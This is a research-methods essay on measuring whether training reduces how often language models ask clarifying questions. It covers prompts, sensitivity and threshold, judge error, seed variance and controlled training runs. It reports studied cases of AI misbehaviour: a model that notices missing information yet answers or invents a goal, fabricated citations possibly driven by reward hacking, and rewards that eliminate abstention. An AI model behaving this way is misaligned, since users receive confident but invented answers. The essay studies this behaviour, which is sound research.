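Testing an agent before and after training also requires a prompt and a rule for counting questions. Some models ask questions more than twice as often with one prompt as with another. A judge that misses some questions can make two models look different even when they ask equally often.

### One set of problems, two prompts

Huang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Solving Math Quiz*, built the CRITIC-math dataset from complete problems. They had DeepSeek-R1 split each problem into a goal, the necessary premises and any background. They then removed either the goal or one premise, and R1 wrote up the rest as ordinary text. One original problem states that a bicycle travels at 20 feet per minute and asks for its speed in inches per second. The version with a missing premise leaves out the 20 feet per minute, and the version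 with a missing goal leaves out the question.

The test set has 1,311 incomplete problems from MATH-500 and the easier part of Omni-MATH, along with complete originals. Three PhD students checked 128 of the incomplete problems and disagreed with R1 about five.

The researchers tried two prompts. One contained only the problem. The other also told the model to start its response with "Clarification Question" if it needed information, and otherwise to give an answer. These are the clarification rates on MATH-500 problems with a missing premise:

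| Model | Problem only | Told it could ask |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 21.05% | 48.68% |
| Qwen3 Plus | 21.58% | 51.58% |
| o3-mini | 27.37% | 50.70% |
| Claude 3.7 | 33.68% | 53.42% |
| Grok 3 mini | 34.21% | 55.70% |

R1's rate more than doubled with no change in its weights, a rise about as large as the fall in abstention from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to s1.1. The prompt also changed the gaps between models. On MATH-500 problems with a missing goal, Qwen3 Plus asked 31 percentage points more often than R1 when given only the problem, but 9 points more often when told it could ask. The measured difference between two checkpoints could likewise be large or small depending on the prompt.

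However, the scoring changed along with the prompt. For the problem-only responses, Huang and colleagues had R1 judge whether each response asked for information. For the others, they searched the text for the word "clarification". R1's 28-point rise therefore combines the effects of both changes. If the judge missed half of the questions, the true problem-only rate would be about 42%, and most of the rise would come from the scoring. There is no sign that the judge missed that many, but Huang and colleagues don't report checking it against human labels.

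The results for missing goals have another weakness, because a sensible reader can sometimes guess the goal. One problem describes a point *w* that results from rotating another point by 45 degrees, but doesn't state a goal. R1 calculated *w*, the obvious choice. Another problem contains only an instruction to work without a calculator, and R1 invented a triangle and gave its area as 17/2. The scoring counts both responses equally as failures to ask.

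### Sensitivity and threshold

In signal detection theory, which Laubrock used, d′ measures *sensitivity*, or here how well a model's questions separate incomplete problems from complete ones. The theory also defines a *threshold*, often called the criterion (c), which measures how reluctant the model is to ask. If *H* is the share of incomplete problems on which the model asks and *F* is the share of complete ones, then

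```
sensitivity:   d′ = z(H) − z(F)
threshold:     c  = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]
```

A positive threshold means that the model misses incomplete problems more often than it asks needlessly about complete ones. Ask-F1 also accounts for needless questions, but it is a single number, so it can't distinguish sensitivity from threshold.

For R1 on the MATH-500 problems with a missing premise, the calculation is:

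| Prompt | H | F | z(H) | z(F) | Sensitivity | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 21.05% | 0.41% | −0.80 | −2.64 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Told it could ask | 48.68% | 1.23% | −0.03 | −2.25 | 2.2 | 1.1 |

The threshold fell by 0.6, with a standard error of roughly 0.2, so R1 clearly became more likely to ask. The 0.4 rise in sensitivity is much less certain. Its standard error is also about 0.4, because the values of *F* correspond to only one and three questions on 243 complete problems. On Omni-MATH, where R1 asked questions about 9 and 10 of 266 complete problems, the threshold fell from 1.4 to 1.0 and sensitivity rose from 0.9 to 1.6. That rise is unlikely to be due to chance, but the change of scoring may account for part of it.

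Some models never asked a question about a complete MATH-500 problem, so their share is 0, for which *z* is infinite. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the number of questions and 1 to the number of problems, so 0 out of 243 becomes 0.5 out of 244. The estimate then depends heavily on the correction. The best remedy is to test many more complete problems.

How to restore question-asking depends on whether training raises the threshold or lowers sensitivity. If it only raises the threshold, the model can still distinguish incomplete requests from complete ones, and a different prompt or a modest reward may be enough to make it ask questions again. If it lowers sensitivity, encouraging questions would also produce more of them on complete requests, and the model would have to relearn the distinction.

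Huang and colleagues trained two models that illustrate the first case. Both started from Qwen3-8B-Base and went through SFT on R1's solutions to complete problems and its questions about incomplete ones. One learned only from R1's final responses, the other from its chains of thought as well. Here are their results on MATH-500 problems with a missing premise, with the same prompt and scoring for both:

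| Training examples | H | F | Sensitivity | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final responses only | 78.4% | 4.1% | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Chains of thought and final responses | 57.4% | 1.2% | 2.4 | 1.0 |

The second model asked 21 points less often, nearly all because of a higher threshold for asking. Its sensitivity on Omni-MATH was somewhat lower (1.6 against 1.9), but that difference could be due to chance. In this experiment, learning to reason at length seems to have made the model more reluctant to ask without greatly weakening its ability to notice missing information.

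Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) provide further evidence in *Sensitivity or Criterion?* that training can move the threshold alone. They asked models yes-or-no questions about whether to use a tool, such as a humidifier in a very dry room. They then copied four open-weight models, shifted the copies' internal activations towards acting, and trained the original models to imitate the copies. All four became readier to act, three of them clearly so, with no significant change in sensitivity. Training on the correct answers instead both raised sensitivity and moved the threshold.

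Dong and colleagues also switched reasoning on and off. Reasoning significantly increased sensitivity only in models with 4 billion parameters or fewer. In Qwen3-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-27B, it mainly made the models more likely to act. These tests didn't measure how often models asked users questions, but a similar shift could make a model ask fewer clarifying questions in thinking mode even if it recognised missing information just as well as it did without thinking.

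Prompts also seem to affect thresholds more than sensitivity. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) tested 13 models with eight types of system prompt. Every model refused more readily with prompts that prioritised refusing than with prompts that prioritised answering. Changes in the ability to tell unsafe requests from safe ones were smaller and varied in direction between models. Separately from this analysis of refusals, the study found that prompts encouraging clarifying questions raised their share of responses from 32.3% with the other prompts to 47.4%, without any change to the models.

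### Recognising a gap without asking

R1's reasoning traces give some idea of why it so seldom asks. Huang and colleagues examined the traces from problems on which R1 should have asked but didn't. When a premise was missing and the prompt gave no instruction about asking, R1 tried to deal with the gap in 77% of these traces, for example by testing possible values, and recognised the need for a question in 24%. In one trace R1 wrote that "the best approach here is to request more details" and drafted a question, then answered the problem anyway.

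The true shares may be higher, because the judge read only the first ten steps of longer traces. They may also be lower, because the judge knew what was missing from each problem and may have interpreted vague doubts generously. When the goal was missing, R1 recognised the need to ask a question in only 1% of the traces and made up a goal in 95%. R1 therefore often seems to notice a missing premise and carry on, but it seldom treats a missing goal as a reason to ask.

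In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) compared whether models notice ambiguity unprompted with whether they recognize it when asked directly. They used 1,000 factual questions from AmbigQA, of which 575 were ambiguous, such as one that asks who played Annie without naming the film. They asked ten models to answer each question and, separately, to judge whether it was ambiguous. The table gives results for five models without retrieved documents. The sensitivity and threshold are calculated from the models' judgments using the formulas above.

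| Model | Ambiguous questions judged ambiguous | Clear questions judged ambiguous | Sensitivity | Threshold | Asked when answering ambiguous questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5 | −0.6 | 0.5% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 0.6 | 0.2 | 2.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 0.0 | −0.5 | 1.9% |

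Su and Cardie conclude that models detect ambiguity but don't show it. The models clearly don't show it, since none asked about more than 5% of the ambiguous questions. The evidence that they detect it is weaker than it looks. GPT-4.1 identified three quarters of the ambiguous questions but also called half of the clear ones ambiguous. GPT-4 and GPT-4o differ by 65 points in the first column but hardly at all in sensitivity, so GPT-4o mostly calls more questions ambiguous. Qwen2.5-14B, the larger of the two open-weight models in the study, could not distinguish ambiguous questions from clear ones.

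Part of the gap between judging and asking also comes from the prompts. The answering prompt called for a direct answer, which discourages questions. The judging prompt listed many ways a question can be ambiguous, which probably made models more likely to find ambiguity. Some of AmbigQA's "clear" questions may actually be ambiguous, which would make the models' judgments look worse than they are.

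Yes-or-no judgments can also reflect a bias towards one answer word. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, three Qwen3.5 models answered "No" to most questions, whether asked if an action was wise or if it was a mistake. Asking a checkpoint about ambiguity in two opposite wordings would reveal such a bias.

Most of the models date from 2024 or earlier, although the text names Claude 3.5 models and one of the paper's tables lists Claude 4.5 versions. None is a dedicated reasoning model, so the study doesn't test whether reasoning training widens the gap between noticing and asking. Researchers could use the same design to test this by giving both tasks to a reasoning model and its parent.

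### Errors by the judge

Most of the studies covered so far use a language model to decide whether a response asks a question or abstains. The judge's mistakes affect the measured rate in a predictable way, which Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, describe with a formula from medical screening. Let *t* be the share of real questions that the judge recognises, and *f* the share of other responses that it mistakes for questions. Then

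```
measured rate = true rate × t  +  (1 − true rate) × f
```

Suppose two models both ask the user a question in 40% of responses. The first writes short responses in which a question is hard to miss. The second often asks its question at the end of a long discussion, and the judge overlooks many of these questions.

| | Short responses | Long responses |
|---|---|---|
| True clarification rate | 40% | 40% |
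| Questions the judge recognises (*t*) | 95% | 60% |
| Other responses mistaken for questions (*f*) | 2% | 2% |
| Measured clarification rate | 39.2% | 25.2% |

The judge caused a 14-point gap. If the second model were a reasoning model fine-tuned from the first, readers could easily mistake this gap for an effect of training.

If *t* and *f* are known, researchers can reverse the formula:

```
true rate = (measured rate − f) / (t − f)
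```

Estimating *t* and *f* requires human-labelled responses. In one example from Lee and colleagues, about 200 are enough to narrow the confidence interval to 10 points. The labelled responses need to come from both models, because the judge may make different errors on each. Using 95% for both models in the example above would put the second model's rate at 25% and would not remove the false gap.

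*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case in which judges' uneven errors reversed the ranking of two models. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen2.5 7B. Two judges were much worse at assessing Gemma's answers than Qwen's, and their raw verdicts put Gemma about 12 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates widened that gap to 33 points for one judge and 22 for the other.

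Existing checks of judges are too limited to rule this out for clarifying questions. Kirichenko and colleagues checked their judge only on chat models' responses, so its accuracy on reasoning models such as s1.1 is unknown. Gupta and Tanwisuth's judge saw only the response, not the request, and one person who checked 105 of its labels agreed with 68.6% of them. Their study's clarification rate of 32.3% without any encouragement to ask is surprisingly high, given that most of the requests are harmful, are safe but sensitive, or contain conflicting instructions. The judge may have counted some responses that few people would call clarifying questions.

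A measured rate near zero can be misleading if the judge misses most cases. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge for customer-transaction agents that recognised only about a fifth of the problem patterns it was meant to detect. It reported a rate of 0% on one set of conversations, but that result set no upper limit on the true rate. If a judge recognises a fifth of the questions a model asks and makes no other errors, a model that asks questions in 15% of its responses would score 3%. Researchers should read a sample of a checkpoint's responses themselves before concluding that it has stopped asking questions.

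### Which part of the response to score

A user can reply to a question only if it appears in the final response. Open-weight reasoning models usually produce the chain of thought and the final response as one text, so researchers have to separate them before scoring. When a problem lacked a premise and the prompt gave no instruction about asking, R1 asked the user in about 20% of cases across the two collections. In 24% of the remaining traces, it recognised the need for a question. If the judge counted those traces too, the measured rate would rise to about 39%. The rate for an instruct model without a separate chain of thought would not rise, so the comparison would favour the reasoning model.

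A text search has the same problem, because the word "clarification" may appear in a chain of thought that repeats the prompt or concludes that no question is needed.

Some final responses contain both an answer and a clarifying question. Huang and colleagues asked several models how many 60-centimetre tiles a 6-metre-long living room needs, without giving the room's width. Gemini 2.5 Pro calculated 10 tiles for the length, gave totals for two possible widths, and asked the user for the real one. Huang and colleagues count this as making assumptions and credit only o3-mini with asking. Su and Cardie's judge counts any clarifying question, even if the response also contains an answer, so it would presumably have counted Gemini's response as asking.

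Training could make responses that both answer and ask a clarifying question more common. Suppose that, out of 100 responses, a model only asks in 20 and both answers and asks in 5. After training, those counts are 12 and 20. The clarification rate falls from 20% to 12% under the strict rule, which counts only the first kind, but rises from 25% to 32% under the lenient rule, which counts both. Reporting the two kinds separately avoids having to choose between the rules.

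### Base models without a chat format

The choice of prompt matters even more when one of the checkpoints is a base model. The main difficulty is that a base model may continue the conversation on the user's behalf, as V3-Base did. A researcher can write the request as a plain transcript with labelled speakers and cut off the output when the next user turn begins. A clarifying question is then scored as a clarifying question, even if the model would have gone on to invent the user's reply.

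Testing the trained model with the same transcript as the base model keeps the prompt constant, but the trained model's developers may not have used that format in training. Testing the trained model in its own chat template as well would show how much the format matters. If its clarification rate is 10% with the transcript and 30% with the template, comparing the base model with the transcript to the trained model with the template includes a 20-point difference caused by the format rather than the weights. Differences in sampling settings can distort the comparison in the same way.

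Another option is to teach the base model a chat format with a small amount of SFT, but the examples also teach it whether to ask for clarification. When Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base only on the complete problems in their data, it asked for clarification on 0.5% of the MATH-500 problems with a missing premise. When they trained it only on incomplete problems, it asked for clarification on 100% of the problems with a missing premise and 100% of the complete ones. No set of examples is neutral, so the clarification rate of a base model prepared this way mostly reflects the examples.

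Researchers could compare probabilities instead of generating responses. They would score each request by how much more probability the model assigns to the opening of a clarifying question than to the opening of an answer. They could then calculate how often a randomly chosen incomplete request scores higher than a randomly chosen complete one, where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect separation. A general tendency not to ask lowers every score equally and leaves this percentage unchanged. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* uses a similar measure for decisions about acting, and that measure stayed the same after the training that shifted the threshold. For a base model, such a measure would indicate whether the model distinguishes incomplete requests from complete ones, but not how often it would ask a real user for clarification.

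## A comparison that could separate the causes

A pair of published checkpoints can show that the later model asks fewer clarifying questions than the earlier one. To find out why, a researcher needs a comparison in which different causes would produce different results. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) did much of this for invented citations, and most of the design would carry over to clarifying questions.

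### The citation study

Naboulsi wanted to know whether models invent citations because training rewards answers that look well sourced. Before querying any model, Naboulsi registered the hypotheses, the statistical models and the rules for excluding data, and fixed a set of 900 questions. Registration stops a researcher from trying several analyses and reporting the most convenient one.

The twelve checkpoints came from three staged families: Tülu 3 at 8 billion parameters, Tülu 3 at 70 billion, and OLMo 2 at 13 billion. Each family had a base model, an SFT checkpoint, a DPO checkpoint and the final release. Every checkpoint answered every question under four prompts. One contained only the question, one also requested at least two citations, and one added that admitting uncertainty was better than guessing. The last requested a long answer but didn't mention sources, because a longer answer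 has more room for invented citations.

The table gives the estimated share of responses with at least one invented citation.

| Checkpoints | Neutral prompt | Citations requested | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 9.0% | 0.8% | −8.3 |
| Post-trained | 34.2% | 73.7% | +39.5 |

When the prompt requested citations, fabrication rose by 39.5 percentage points in the post-trained models and fell by 8.3 points in the base models. The effect of the prompt therefore depended on training, which statisticians call an interaction, and its size here is 47.8 points. In the post-trained models, requesting citations also produced 28 points more fabrication than requesting a long answer, so length alone can't explain the rise.

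The fall in the base models means less than it seems to, because base models rarely cite anything and these three mostly stopped when the prompt requested citations. Naboulsi later added three more checkpoints, including the base version of Qwen2.5-72B, which invented citations in 48% of responses to the neutral prompt and 72% when asked for them. With all fifteen checkpoints, the interaction was 41.5 points. A study of clarifying questions would do better to start from a parent that can already chat, such as a DPO checkpoint.

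Another registered prediction also failed. Naboulsi expected training to raise fabrication most on questions about obscure sources, which exist but which a model is unlikely to have memorised. The rate on those questions rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% at the final stage, but it rose about as steeply on questions about well-known sources. The twelve checkpoints gave only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the registered size (the test's power). With fifteen checkpoints, power rose to 83%, and the estimated effect was slightly opposite to the prediction.

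Naboulsi also reports problems with the scoring. The registered plan accepted any citation that the reference databases matched, but a hand check found that only 12 of 20 such matches were right. Without the later correction, the interaction is 33.5 points. Partway through the work, the language-model judge began labelling more citations as fabricated. The mix of checkpoints and prompts was nearly the same before and after this change, so the drift could not by itself create a difference between checkpoints, as it could have if the judge had scored all the base models first.

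### Why the reward remains unproven

Naboulsi does not conclude that the reward caused the invented citations, because the study never changed a reward. It compared checkpoints that developers had already trained, and each stage changed both the data and the method. Ordinary instruction-following could produce the same results, because a model that has learned to do what users request but can't look anything up will invent sources when asked for them.

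The timing also fits a reward explanation poorly. Compared with the base models, the odds of fabrication were about 10 times as high after SFT, 17 times as high after DPO, and still 17 times as high after the final stage. Most of the rise therefore came during SFT, when the models were learning to imitate examples, and the final stage produced no measurable further increase.

Naboulsi showed that a careless reward could favour the behaviour. A simple preference model, trained only on surface features of citations, scored the final release's response higher than the base model's in 86% of pairs. The figure fell to 52% when both responses had the same number of citations, so the preference was almost entirely for more citations. This does not establish whether any developer's actual reward worked this way.

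### The same design for clarifying questions

A study of clarifying questions needs a parent and its child, a complete and an incomplete version of each task, and two prompts. One prompt is neutral and the other tells the model that it may ask the user questions. All eight combinations should use the same agent software and the same way of contacting the user. A third prompt could request careful work without mentioning questions, for the same reason that Naboulsi included the long-answer prompt. The researcher should register the main comparison and the definition of a question in advance, and shuffle the two checkpoints' responses before a judge sees them.

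The complete tasks show how much the model's general tendency to ask has changed. Subtracting that change leaves the part specific to tasks with something missing:

```
difference in differences = (child − parent) on incomplete tasks
                          − (child − parent) on complete tasks
```

The clarification rates in this table are invented, to show the calculation:

| Tasks and prompt | Parent | Child | Change in points |
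|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete, neutral | 44% | 34% | −10 |
| Complete, neutral | 12% | 8% | −4 |
| Incomplete, questions permitted | 70% | 66% | −4 |
| Complete, questions permitted | 20% | 17% | −3 |

With the neutral prompt, the estimate is −10 − (−4) = −6 points. The child asks fewer questions in general, and its rate of asking on incomplete tasks has fallen by a further 6 points. With permission to ask, the estimate is −4 − (−3) = −1 point. If real data looked like this, most of the loss would disappear once the prompt allowed questions.

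The subtraction also removes some scoring errors. If the judge mistakes 3% more of the parent's statements than of the child's for questions, and does so on both kinds of task, the error cancels. An error remains if the judge misses questions mainly in long responses and the child writes long responses mainly on incomplete tasks.

An interaction in percentage points can disappear on another scale. In the invented table, the odds of asking under the neutral prompt fall by nearly the same amount on incomplete tasks (34%) and complete ones (36%). The signal-detection measure d′ is also about 1.0 for both checkpoints. So the child asks about fewer gaps, as the −6 points indicate, but it's no worse at telling incomplete tasks from complete ones. The researcher should choose the scale in advance, based on whether missed gaps or the ability to tell the tasks apart matters. The citation study avoids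 the problem because the prompt moved the two groups in opposite directions, which is an interaction on any of these scales.

### How many tasks it takes

To detect a fall from *p*₁ to *p*₂ with 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, each checkpoint needs about

```
n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²
```

tasks. For a fall from 44% to 34%, this is 7.84 × (0.246 + 0.224) / 0.01, or about 370 tasks per checkpoint, if the samples are independent.

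An interaction combines four measured rates instead of two, so it has more random error. Detecting a 10-point interaction takes about twice as many tasks in each cell, around 740, if all four rates are in the same range. Detecting the 6-point estimate in the invented table would take about 1,400 tasks per cell, even though the low rates on complete tasks reduce the error. Showing that this estimate differs between the two prompts (−6 against −1) would take more than 4,000. A study with a few hundred tasks should therefore register the fall on incomplete tasks alone as its main comparison.

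Giving both checkpoints the same tasks reduces the number of tasks needed, because hard or odd tasks then affect both. Suppose the parent asks and the child doesn't on 20% of the tasks, and the reverse happens on 10%. The rate of asking still falls by 10 points, but a paired test would need only about 230 tasks. Repeating tasks helps much less than adding new ones. Ten attempts at each of 37 tasks provide far less information than one attempt at each of 370, because attempts at the same task tend to turn out alike.

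### One released pair is one training run

With enough tasks, a researcher can establish that a particular child asks less than its parent. Whether that kind of training generally makes models ask less is a different question, because the pair contains only one training run. A second run from the same parent, with another random seed, would produce a different child. For a single pair, the uncertainty about the training's typical effect is

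```
total standard error = √(variation between runs² + error from tasks²)
```

Suppose that repeated runs have a standard deviation of 5 points. With 370 tasks per checkpoint, the error from tasks is 3.6 points and the total is 6.1. With 3,700 tasks, the error from tasks drops to 1.1 points, but the total is still 5.1, so a 10-point fall would remain within two standard errors of zero. A single pair also cannot show whether 5 points is the right figure. Naboulsi had a related problem. The registered plan had 23 checkpoints and 97.5% power for the prediction that failed, but the study tested only twelve, and asking each one 900 questions could not make up for the missing models.

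*Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) provides the closest evidence on a choice like whether to ask a question. Mendi and Bent used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B to decide whether to speak or stay silent in a group conversation, then measured how much the decision depended on the content of the model's reasoning. Three runs with the same accuracy reward but different seeds gave values of +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110 for this dependence. Each value was statistically significant across the test examples, so a team with only one run could have confidently reported either sign.

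Some behaviours vary much more across seeds than others, even in the same models. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned a Qwen model three times to reason in Greek, changing only the seed. All three models reasoned in Greek, but their accuracy was 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%, and the share of responses without the requested answer line ranged from 3% to 41%. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) measured variation over three seeds in reinforcement learning on code. The standard deviation was about 1 point or less for the share of problems solved on the first attempt, but up to 3.3 points for the rate of failures from exceeding resource limits.

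Less asking would probably be a side effect of training, since few developers aim for it, and side effects can vary from one training run to the next. Fine-tuning on insecure code can make a model misaligned on unrelated questions, but *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found this consistently across seeds in only 2 of 12 open models. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports, as its most extreme case, a small Llama model whose harmfulness score was 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the seed. A released checkpoint may also be unusual among models trained with the same recipe. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) retrained BERT, an early language model, many times and found that the original release looked like an outlier.

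In *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, Sahu and Pandey (2026) describe an early attempt to train a computer-use agent to click a particular filter. The agent succeeded on 0 of 14 tests, and they concluded that this kind of training could not work. They withdrew that conclusion after five runs of the same update gave success rates of 81%, 24%, 86%, 0% and 76%. The seed accounted for at most a tenth of the variance. On the hardest task, nearly half came from the choice of training batch, so repeated runs should use fresh training tasks as well as new seeds.

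Part of the apparent variation between runs can be measurement noise. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) compared which problems different runs seemed unable to learn. Testing one unchanged checkpoint twice produced about 81% as much disagreement as comparing separately trained checkpoints. A study of clarifying questions should likewise test at least one checkpoint twice.

Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practical guide to this kind of training, gives the number of runs needed in each group:

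```
runs per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × SD² / effect²
```

If the standard deviation between runs is 5 points, detecting a 5-point effect takes 16 runs per group. The same formula gives four runs per group for a 10-point effect, but five or six would be safer because it underestimates the number needed for such small groups. Results on Sahu and Pandey's clicking tasks varied so much that distinguishing two success rates 18 points apart would take about 46 runs per group.

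### Training runs that isolate the cause

Repeated runs can establish that a recipe makes a model ask fewer questions, but not which part of the recipe is responsible. To find that out, researchers have to train the same parent checkpoint several times, with each variant differing from a reference run in one respect. The reference run below uses reinforcement learning on incomplete tasks, where only success is rewarded and nobody is available to answer questions.

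| Other run from the same parent | What changes | What a difference in asking would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on recorded solutions to the same tasks | The training method | Reinforcement learning has an effect beyond practice on the tasks |
| Reinforcement learning with random rewards | The link between success and reward | Rewarding success matters |
| Credit for useful questions | The reward | The original reward discouraged asking |
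| A simulated user who answers | The environment | The absence of a user discouraged asking |

If another model wrote the recorded solutions for the SFT run, the child may pick up that model's habits, so the parent should write them. Keeping only the correct solutions would also favour lucky guesses over asking questions, much as the reward does. An SFT run on unfiltered solutions would show the effect of practice on the tasks without that selection.

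Kirouane and Petrocheilos used the random-reward control. After SFT, 24% of their model's answers lacked the requested final line. Reinforcement learning with checked answers reduced this to 2.5%. Random rewards left it about the same, so the improvement depended on what the reward measured.

Shi and colleagues' mathematics experiment, in which a tenth of the problems were unanswerable, changed the tasks and the reward at the same time. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) separates these changes in some of a set of twelve runs. Two groups received the same prompts, each specifying a threshold for abstaining. The reward used the specified threshold in one group and a fixed value of 0.75 in the other.

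Changing the reward can have a large effect on how often a model abstains. *TruthRL* (2025) compares a two-level reward, which treats "I don't know" as a wrong answer, with a three-level reward, which scores it between right and wrong. Abstention soon fell almost to zero with the two-level reward but persisted with the three-level one. *KARL* (2026) also reports that the two-level reward eliminated abstention, but it finds that a fixed three-level reward could make a model abstain so much early in training that it stopped learning.

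The size of the credit may matter less than whether there is any. In *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026), a wrong answer earned −1, and five separate runs used rewards between −1 and 0 for abstention. At −1 the model answered nearly everything. At −0.9 it abstained far more, and raising the reward further made little difference. This is probably because GRPO usually divides each response's advantage by the spread of rewards in its group, so in a group with only wrong answers and abstentions, a gap of 0.1 affects the training update as much as a gap of 1. A small credit for clarifying questions could have a similarly abrupt effect, so researchers should try several values, including very small ones.

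To isolate the effect of having a user, both groups should train on the same tasks, with the same reward for success and the same tool for asking questions. In one group a simulated user answers, and in the other the tool returns a message that nobody is available. Removing the tool from the second group would also change its prompt and leave it without practice in using the tool. After training, both groups should take the same test with a user who answers. Teams that already train agents with simulated people, as Li, Jin and colleagues did in *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), would mainly need to add the second group of runs.

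Apriel-1.5, a 15-billion-parameter open-weight model trained without reinforcement learning or preference tuning, is a suitable parent for the reasoning version of this experiment. Pardinas, Kamalloo and colleagues (2026), in *Apriel-Reasoner*, trained it with reinforcement learning on public data for mathematics, code, instruction following, puzzles and single-turn function calling. Their chosen checkpoint took about 36 hours on 64 H100 GPUs, or roughly 2,300 GPU-hours. At that rate, five runs for each of four reinforcement-learning groups would take about 46,000 GPU-hours. Agentic training would probably take more GPU-hours per run, because each attempt takes longer.
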